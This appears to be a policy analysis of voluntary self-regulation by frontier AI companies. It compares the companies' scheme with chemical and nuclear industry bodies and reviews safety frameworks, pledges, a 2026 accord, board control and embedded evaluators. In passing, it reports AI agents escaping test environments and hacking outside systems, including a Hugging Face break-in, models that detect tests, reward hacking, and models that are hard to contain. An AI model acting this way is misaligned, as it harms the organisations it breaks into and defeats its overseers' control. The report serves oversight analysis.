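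An accident at a member firm did less damage to other firms' shares than before, but members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members. Barnett and King think the reason was better communication, since members gave thousands of plant tours and the association helped them respond to emergencies. They did not measure communication directly, and other changes after 1989 may have contributed. They tested whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal and found no evidence of it.

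The three results are compatible because companies had different incentives on accidents, pollution and reputation. In terms of the incentive model, preventing accidents was largely in each firm's own interest. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, a company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention, and it then saves on liability and insurance. The programme encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers. Cutting pollution was generally not in a firm's own interest, because it requires expensive equipment and the law did not limit several of the chemicals in the inventory, so a company often earned nothing by making its plant cleaner.

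Reputation depended on what outsiders could see, and a neighbour could judge a plant tour but not whether the plant emitted more than others of its type. King and Lenox describe membership as a potential "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike. An industry can therefore regain public trust without fixing the original problem, so better public opinion or steadier share prices would be poor evidence that an AI scheme had improved safety.

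### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, many utility managers had treated nuclear plants like any other power station and concentrated on output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its first chairman explained that an event at any plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Rees considers INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the fullest account of its early years.

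INPO sends inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to every American nuclear plant. The teams look for excellence in safety, beyond what the law requires. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Each plant receives a numerical grade, and the reports are confidential.

Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank. After a review by senior executives, INPO had more authority. If a company ignores a bad report, INPO can now take the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or even a shutdown.

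In slides for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, put the engagement of chief executives first among five reasons for INPO's success. Chief executives attend the inspectors' debriefings and meet one another at a conference, so an executive with a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses it endangers.

A poor grade also costs money, because insurers take it into account. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the federal regulator, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

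INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

People disagree about how much INPO's success depends on the NRC. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits private criticism and the involvement of top executives rather than federal authority or penalties. King and Lenox suspect that INPO worked because the NRC could punish companies that cheated. Both could be right, since a chief executive has more reason to listen to colleagues when a regulator may step in. The executives were also judging their own scheme. After the 2010 oil spill in the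 Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted one in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

The evidence that INPO made plants safer is indirect. A year after the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors were running about 60 per cent of the time, and by 2010 the figure had been above 90 per cent for three years. Reactors that run steadily probably have fewer faults, but running time is a poor measure of the chance of a rare, severe accident. Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities had commercial reasons to keep their reactors running. Rees's detailed history can show how INPO changed the behaviour of particular companies, but not how many accidents it prevented.

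### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King, who worked on two of the chemical studies, says such schemes need credible sanctions, sophisticated stakeholders, transparency and third-party verification. INPO doesn't meet all of these requirements, because the public can't read its reports. It comes closer to meeting a condition proposed by King and Lenox, that "informed outsiders" should be able to punish bad performance, because insurers and the NRC can do so even when the public knows nothing.

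The table compares the two schemes with frontier AI on five conditions. These conditions are hypotheses, because the chemical and nuclear industries differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which differences mattered.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | All US operators, with limited competition | A handful of leading firms, in intense competition |
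| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Apparent, but hard to measure |
| Measurable performance | Public data on emissions, reported under federal law | Inspection grades and operating records | Tests that companies largely choose themselves |
| Sanctions | No expulsions | Peer pressure, insurance costs, appeals to company boards | None stated in the accord |
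| Regulator in the background | Enforced the law but not the codes | Could close a plant | No federal agency with similar powers |

The small number of AI firms is an advantage, but competition between them partly offsets it. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities. A utility therefore lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its training and testing could give away valuable secrets. A joint body for AI would probably need its own inspectors and would have to pay enough to attract them from the companies.

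AI companies seem to share a reputation, since the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents led to demands for safety measures across the industry. A well-known brand may not protect a company from the effects of a rival's failure. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company that issued the recall. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a self-regulation scheme, but chemical companies protected theirs without reducing pollution any faster.

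Measurement is a more serious problem. The law required members and non-members of Responsible Care to report the same emissions, so researchers could show that the programme failed to cut pollution. Frontier AI has no equivalent inventory, and the available test results are less reliable because models can detect when they are being tested. There are also too few companies and serious incidents for a similar statistical analysis. The accident study covered 304 accidents over almost 24,000 plant-years and produced only a borderline result.

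A second programme in the chemical trade suggests that commercial pressure could lead to sanctions in AI. The association of chemical distributors, which handle chemicals between manufacturer and customer, required its members to accept outside checks. Nash records that it ended the memberships of three companies in 1995 and nine more after it introduced on-site audits in 1998, because they had refused to take part. Its members wanted strict checks because the manufacturers that supplied them demanded proof of safe handling, and a single audit was easier than a separate one for each supplier. In AI, large customers, insurers and providers of computing power could make similar demands. Congress could also copy the Price-Anderson Act and make developers share the cost of one another's accidents, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others.

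A regulator helps a private scheme only if it can act on what the scheme finds. The Environmental Protection Agency policed chemical plants throughout the 1990s, but it did not enforce the codes of Responsible Care, which asked for cuts that the law did not require. INPO could report a dangerous plant to an agency that could close it. If SAFA found that a member was hiding dangerous test results, it could tell the government, but no federal agency has a comparable power to make the company withdraw its model. The nuclear industry already had a system of licences and inspections when it added a private body, but AI companies are trying to build the private body first.

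## What AI companies have promised and whether they kept it

With no joint body in place, frontier AI companies work mostly under rules they write themselves. Most large developers have a safety framework, and many have also signed joint pledges, usually at a government's invitation. A company can't rewrite a joint pledge alone, as it can its own framework, but most pledges are worded so loosely that outsiders struggle to tell whether anyone has broken them.

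### How a safety framework works

A safety framework consists of if-then rules. The company describes a dangerous capability in advance, chooses tests for it, and lists the safeguards it will need if a model has the capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The company also commits before it has a finished model to sell.

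The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies this approach to biological weapons. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model counts as High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if the comparison included other companies' recent models, each new model would seem to add little, and a company could keep releasing better models without ever crossing the threshold.

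OpenAI and other developers can't safely let novices try to make a weapon with a model's help, so they rely on substitute tests, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. These tests are better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. A low score is fairly reassuring, as long as the model performed as well as it could. A high score proves much less, because making a pathogen also takes materials and practical skill, so a company whose model scores high can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

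According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI did so in July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on the user's behalf. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High, without definitive evidence that it had crossed the High threshold.

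A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For ChatGPT Agent, the safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations automatically and banning users who tried to misuse it. A Critical model would also need safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

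To apply this one threshold, OpenAI itself has to make at least four judgements: how much help is meaningful, which tests can stand in for the real task, how much risk is acceptable, and whether to follow the advisory group's recommendation. The framework still constrains the company somewhat, because staff have to write down these decisions before a launch, and a director, a journalist or a court can ask for them later.

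### What the revisions loosened and tightened

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic published the first of them, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for models with dangerous capabilities, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

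In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Time magazine reported that the company would now delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The revision to its safety policy also added requirements to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models.

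OpenAI and Google DeepMind also changed their frameworks in both directions.

| Framework | Loosened | Tightened | What depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Narrower protection against insiders (May 2025); no more promise to pause alone (February 2026) | A safety roadmap and regular risk reports (February 2026) | Whether Anthropic delays development at all |
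| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Persuasion dropped from the list of tracked dangers (April 2025) | A written report on whether safeguards work (April 2025) | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Adoption of its measures made partly dependent on other developers (February 2025) | A threshold for harmful manipulation, and safety reviews of some large internal deployments (September 2025) | Whether Google DeepMind applies the measures in full |

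OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through its usage rules and other policies instead of its framework. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. They may have had different evidence, or weighed the same evidence differently, but neither had to convince anyone outside the company before making the change.

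Clauses that let a company lower its requirements in response to a rival are meant to address the free-rider problem. Under OpenAI's clause, the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind such clauses works better for misuse than for accidents. A terrorist who can already get help from one careless company's model gains little from a second model of the same kind, so a company that matches its rival's low standard may add only slightly to the risk of misuse. But if a badly controlled model can break out of its test environment, a second company's badly controlled model is an additional danger, however many others exist. A clause that doesn't distinguish between misuse and accidents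 could excuse a company from precautions that are still as useful as before.

A company can respond to its rivals' safeguards only if it knows what they are, but much of that information is confidential. Two companies could therefore each lower their standards, sincerely believing the other had done so first.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) sorts the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 into three groups.

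- On product safety, the companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another.
- On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.
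- On public trust, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, to report what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

In July 2023 the White House applied the pledges to future models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September, when eight more companies joined, it changed the comparison to the most advanced model that the company had produced. A company whose best model was well below GPT-4 could therefore release a better one that the September wording covered but the July wording did not. Neither wording covered a cheaper model that was no more powerful than its predecessor.

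Apple signed the commitments in July 2024, bringing the number of companies to 16. All of them intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The next administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges, so by their own terms they still apply wherever no such regulation exists.

Unlike either White House agreement, the Seoul pledge of May 2024 commits companies to stop if they cannot keep a model's risks below a threshold. The signatories also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That deadline is probably one reason a dozen companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

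Anthropic signed the Seoul pledge, and its 2026 decision to stop promising a unilateral pause is in tension with the pledge's stopping rule. But the pledge let each company set its own threshold for intolerable risk, so an outsider could hardly prove a breach. The company could reply that its model's risk was still below the threshold it had set.

### The accord of September 2026

The accord began with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the companies it covers. He started thinking about it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He sent a draft round before the White House lunch on 29 September, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Administration officials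 also helped to shape the text.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, gives its full title as "The White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's new name for AI. The text runs to fewer than 400 words. As Mascellino describes them, its four commitments are:

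1. Each company sets up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
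3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

Most of the accord concerns procedures. It requires a company to have controls, a team, an auditor and a committee, but does not specify how dangerous a model may be or when a company must stop. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes are similar in this respect.

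The clause on hacking is the exception, because outsiders could see a company break it. Before the signing, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models that got beyond their test environments, and New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) lists Google among the companies that had admitted to hacking by their models. A similar break-in after 29 September would be evidence that a signatory had not met the first commitment. But outsiders would still depend on the company or its victim to report the incident, and a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report.

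Six executives signed: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk. News reports disagree about which company Musk signed for. Mascellino, Duball and New Vision name xAI, the developer of the Grok models, while TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists him under SpaceX. Both names refer to the same AI business, because SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is the better name for the signatory because the White House used it when it listed the six companies in December.

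Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Microsoft's absence leaves a noticeable gap because it develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not restrain developers in China or Europe.

In September, the accord had no penalties or deadlines. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision, pointed out that an audit, the accord's strongest instrument, does not prevent incidents. But he also thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. Trump suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, but according to Kanchwala it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force.

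The four commitments give no company the right to inspect another, and the regular meetings are for agreeing on standards. The commitments are therefore weaker than Musk suggested when he said that the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework. If a signatory neglects its controls, its rivals may not find out before the public does.

### Deadlines and principles in December 2026

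On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed dates for parts of the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists three steps that each company promised to take by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
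- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last item is weaker, because each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance, according to the White House announcement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee first meets after that date would not have broken a promise.

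The dates make the accord easier to check. From 1 January, anyone can see whether a company has announced a roadmap, and a company that has hired an auditor can name it. The quality of the work is harder to judge. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start without a finished standard to apply. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline before anyone had completed an assessment of its controls.

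LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that the repercussions for a company that misses them, if any, are unknown. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which is more accurate because no law or contract requires companies to keep them.

The same week, several developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles invited people from the industry and elsewhere to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that hosts conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft, which has not accepted the accord.

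The ten principles mainly aim to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Even if they did, two people could disagree about whether a model's developer had been prudent. The principles cover more topics than the accord, including the environment, but the accord, with its December dates, gives outsiders far more to check.

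### How companies scored on the 2023 pledges

To examine what companies did after making the 2023 pledges, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the wording of the pledge. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company describes its cybersecurity for weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

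Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 questions, for a total of 480 scores. A company scored 1 on a question if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers looked at documents such as blog posts, technical reports and safety frameworks, supplemented these with an automated search, and counted only what they had found by the end of 2024.

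The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had joined a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

The Forum may not be the reason for this. Its six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all signed in the first round, so they had more time to comply. They are also among the largest developers, with more models to report on and more people to write the reports. Either difference could explain the correlation that Wang and colleagues found.

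Companies scored worst by far on the security of model weights. The average score was 17 per cent, or eight passes out of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight, and the other 11 companies, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, scored zero.

Some of those zeros are less damning than they look, because several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a commitment suited them poorly, and recommend that future pledges address specific companies or a specific part of the supply chain. Companies may also keep quiet about their defences to avoid helping thieves. But five companies did publish something, and a company can confirm that it has a programme against insider threats without explaining how the programme works.

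On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned a full score, so it was possible to give the public adequate evidence for most of the pledge. Companies that did not provide it either had not done the work or had not reported it.

### What public scores miss

A study of this kind measures what companies disclose, which can understate or overstate what they do. A careful company that publishes little gets a low score. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it fair to judge companies by their disclosures because the pledges were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

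The opposite error, crediting a company for a good policy that it ignores, is more worrying for safety. One of the 30 questions is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and the evidence for a yes comes from the company itself. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, which made the comparison fairer but removed the sources most likely to contradict a company's own account. OpenAI had the highest score on evidence up to the end of 2024. That score was based on OpenAI's own publications, so it could not account for the leaked emails about dismissed security warnings, though the emails don't prove it was wrong.

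Yes-or-no questions make scoring more consistent, but they also leave out quality, so a token effort scores the same as a serious one. Two companies get the same point for external red-teaming even if one gives outside experts three months and the other gives them three days.

It is also unclear how much the pledges changed what companies did. The first signatories were already testing their models in 2023 and would probably have continued anyway. A high score can therefore reflect practices that predate the pledge, just as chemical companies could advertise falling emissions that Responsible Care had not caused. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on the steps they have taken to meet each part of it, partly so that readers can tell what the companies would have done without it.

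Other scorecards assess whether a company's safety work is adequate, regardless of what it promised. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on published information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Expert graders can judge quality, which yes-or-no questions don't measure, but their grades depend on what they consider adequate. A company can also fail on a subject it made no promises about. The Index and the study by Wang and colleagues both rate the leading American developers above the rest, and both rely heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

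Vaguely worded pledges are hard to score. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own criteria because the 2023 text did not say what would count as keeping it. They recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. The December deadlines partly do this. "Hire an external auditor" by a given date is specific, but "monitor model safety" could cover many different activities.

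### Learning or backsliding

Critics of self-governance object that a promise means little if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, and they can point to many examples in the revisions of 2025 and 2026. Companies reply that nobody knew in 2023 which tests would work or which safeguards would matter, so a framework that never changed would by now be a bad one. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, makes a similar point in a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, which describes risk management frameworks around the world as still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the 2023 pledges, also say that voluntary measures have the advantage of letting companies try different approaches.

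Both sides have a point, and a revision is best judged by how the company made it. Timing is the easiest part to check. A company that relaxes a rule long before any model comes close to triggering it has less to gain than one that does so just before a launch. Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 looks bad for this reason, because it came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may have been sensible, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had learned something about the risk from insiders or had found the old standard too hard to meet.

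A company's reasons for revising a commitment also matter. If researchers discover that a test does not predict real danger, dropping the test is learning, and the company can publish the result so that others can check it. Anthropic said it gave up the unilateral pause because of what competitors were doing, which is no reason to think the models had become less dangerous. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but the public has lost a protection, and this kind of revision should count as a retreat that the company considers justified.

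OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to its usage policies. It still lists persuasion as a concern and can punish a user for running a manipulative campaign, but it no longer has a rule requiring it to hold back a model that is too persuasive. Anthropic has added risk reports, from which outsiders may learn more about its models than they did from the old policy, but the reports are not a substitute for a promise to stop.

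A company could make its commitments more credible by making its rules harder to loosen than to tighten. It could apply stricter rules at once, but let weaker ones take effect only after several months' notice or only for models it has not begun to train. It could also keep every old version online with the changes marked, and publish how its newest model would have fared under the previous rules. California's 2025 law already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which helps outsiders compare versions. The minimum standards due from the accord's signatories by 31 January 2027 would be a natural place to start, but none of the accord's four commitments covers how a company may change its controls after adopting them.

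## Who checks: safety teams, boards and outside auditors

Under the accord, an internal team, an outside auditor or a board committee might discover that a model is dangerous. Whether the model then stays out of use depends on who can order a stop and who can overrule that person.

### How a warning travels through a company

A concern usually starts with an engineer or tester who notices something odd. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case at OpenAI. In May 2026, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

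OpenAI's leadership has the final say on a release, so everyone below it, including the Safety Advisory Group, can only try to persuade it. In the dispute that the New York Times reported in September 2026, executives heard the staff's warnings and rejected them. Better monitoring might have explained the May traffic sooner, but it would not have helped those staff.

Employees who lose such an argument can resign or go public. Their public statements inform outsiders but do not delay anything. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, stayed but said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

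In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

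The phrase "many employees" does not show how common these doubts are. Still, Anthropic's reply points to a gap in any scheme that only controls releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so a veto over their public release would not have prevented the break-in. Somebody also needs the power to stop training and internal use.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the power of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action while that still makes a difference, provided those people must answer for failing to do so. Warnings and recommendations don't count. A company that claims to have such control should be able to give a person's name, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested; if it has never stopped anything, it should say so.

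Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public would learn the decision-maker's name, but objectors would stay anonymous so that junior staff could object without being punished. They think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is a better measure of success than the number of stops, because frequent stops can mean either vigilant supervision or careless work earlier on.

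Rosenbacke and colleagues support their proposal with fifty older practices, including the football referee and the recall of faulty cars. The list shows that the idea is familiar, not that it would work in an AI company. They acknowledge that governance theory does not establish this either. Three of the four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

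### Who appoints the people in charge

A board can overrule a chief executive, so it matters who chooses the board. Fortune reported in October 2026, after Anthropic filed to go public, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a company of theirs, so public shareholders have almost no control.

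The trust chooses directors but does not decide on releases. If management ignored a serious warning, the trust could elect different directors, who could replace the chief executive. That might take months, while a release decision may take days. The trust's power does not expire, but it can be changed.

The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but it also prevents investors who want more caution from outvoting the founders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity and can do so without losing the vote, so the founders may eventually control the company with a fairly small financial stake. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

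The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the OpenAI company, and the foundation's own board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. At the time, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair did not.

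OpenAI's committee formally has the more direct power, because it can act on one model without replacing anyone. But a committee can stop only what it knows about, and most of its information comes from the managers it may need to overrule.

Neither structure removes the financial pressure to keep going. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years. Trustees who own no shares can ignore the share price, but the company still has to pay for its computers if it holds back its best model.

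### Bringing evaluators inside

In an external audit, people a company does not employ examine its models or safety practices against stated criteria. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as deception and hacking.

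Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues against relying on a test of the final version. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test comes too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before its release. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model, and that models may recognise that they are being tested. According to Apollo, the Hugging Face incident arose too early in development for a final test to have caught it.

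In September 2026, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. In October, Anthropic began with METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

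Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of OpenAI's assessors gave more detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Point | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
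| Scope | Risk assessments across the company | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, tests and records, with more on request |
| Criteria | METR's judgement of the evidence | Each assessor's judgement of the evidence |
| Independence | Evaluators should hold no equity and not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally | Rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods; Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff |
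| Right to publish | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Effect of a finding | No power to stop a model | No power to stop a model; Transluce can take concerns to the foundation's safety committee |

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR. The METR column therefore describes Anthropic's most generous arrangement.

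Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. This includes whether training encourages such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

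A narrow subject lets a small team study one question properly, but nobody is assigned to find risks that fall outside all four subjects. METR's work at Anthropic can cover broader questions, such as how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Six METR employees have equipment and workspace from Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce has access to a handful of OpenAI's models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the reasoning these models write out as they work. It also sees selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access.

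Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

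These limits matter because early evidence of a problem may be informal. The engineers who saw strange traffic in May 2026 had not yet written a report that an assessor could request. An assessor who could talk to them freely, or read their messages, would have been more likely to ask about the traffic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because it is voluntary, but finds that it falls short of Altman's September pledge. He thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord. If it does, a company can keep the accord's promise of outside evaluation while giving evaluators much less access than its chief executive had offered two weeks before signing.

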